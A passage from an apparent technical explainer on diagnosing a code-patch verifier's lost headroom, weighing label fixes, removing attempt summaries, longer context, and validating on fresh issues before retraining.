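Retraining on the last three cases would train the verifier to repeat the test's mistake, so the team should correct those labels first. More tests might catch the patches that miss a condition, and a longer context window would let the verifier score the long attempts.

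The team can check its suspicion about the summaries without new labels by deleting the closing summary from every attempt and rescoring them all. If the verifier's picks then solve 64 issues instead of 58, recovered headroom rises to 9/25, or 0.36, which suggests that the summaries caused much of the loss. If adding a longer context window raises the number solved to 67, recovered headroom reaches 0.48, close to its value on the old agent.

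Since the team chose these repairs after looking at the same 100 issues, some of the improvement may be luck. The team should repeat the measurement on new issues before relying on it. If the result holds, the team does not need to retrain. If recovered headroom falls back towards 0.12, the team has good reason to pay for several thousand labelled attempts by the new agent, from repositories kept separate from the test issues, and add them to the verifier's training data.
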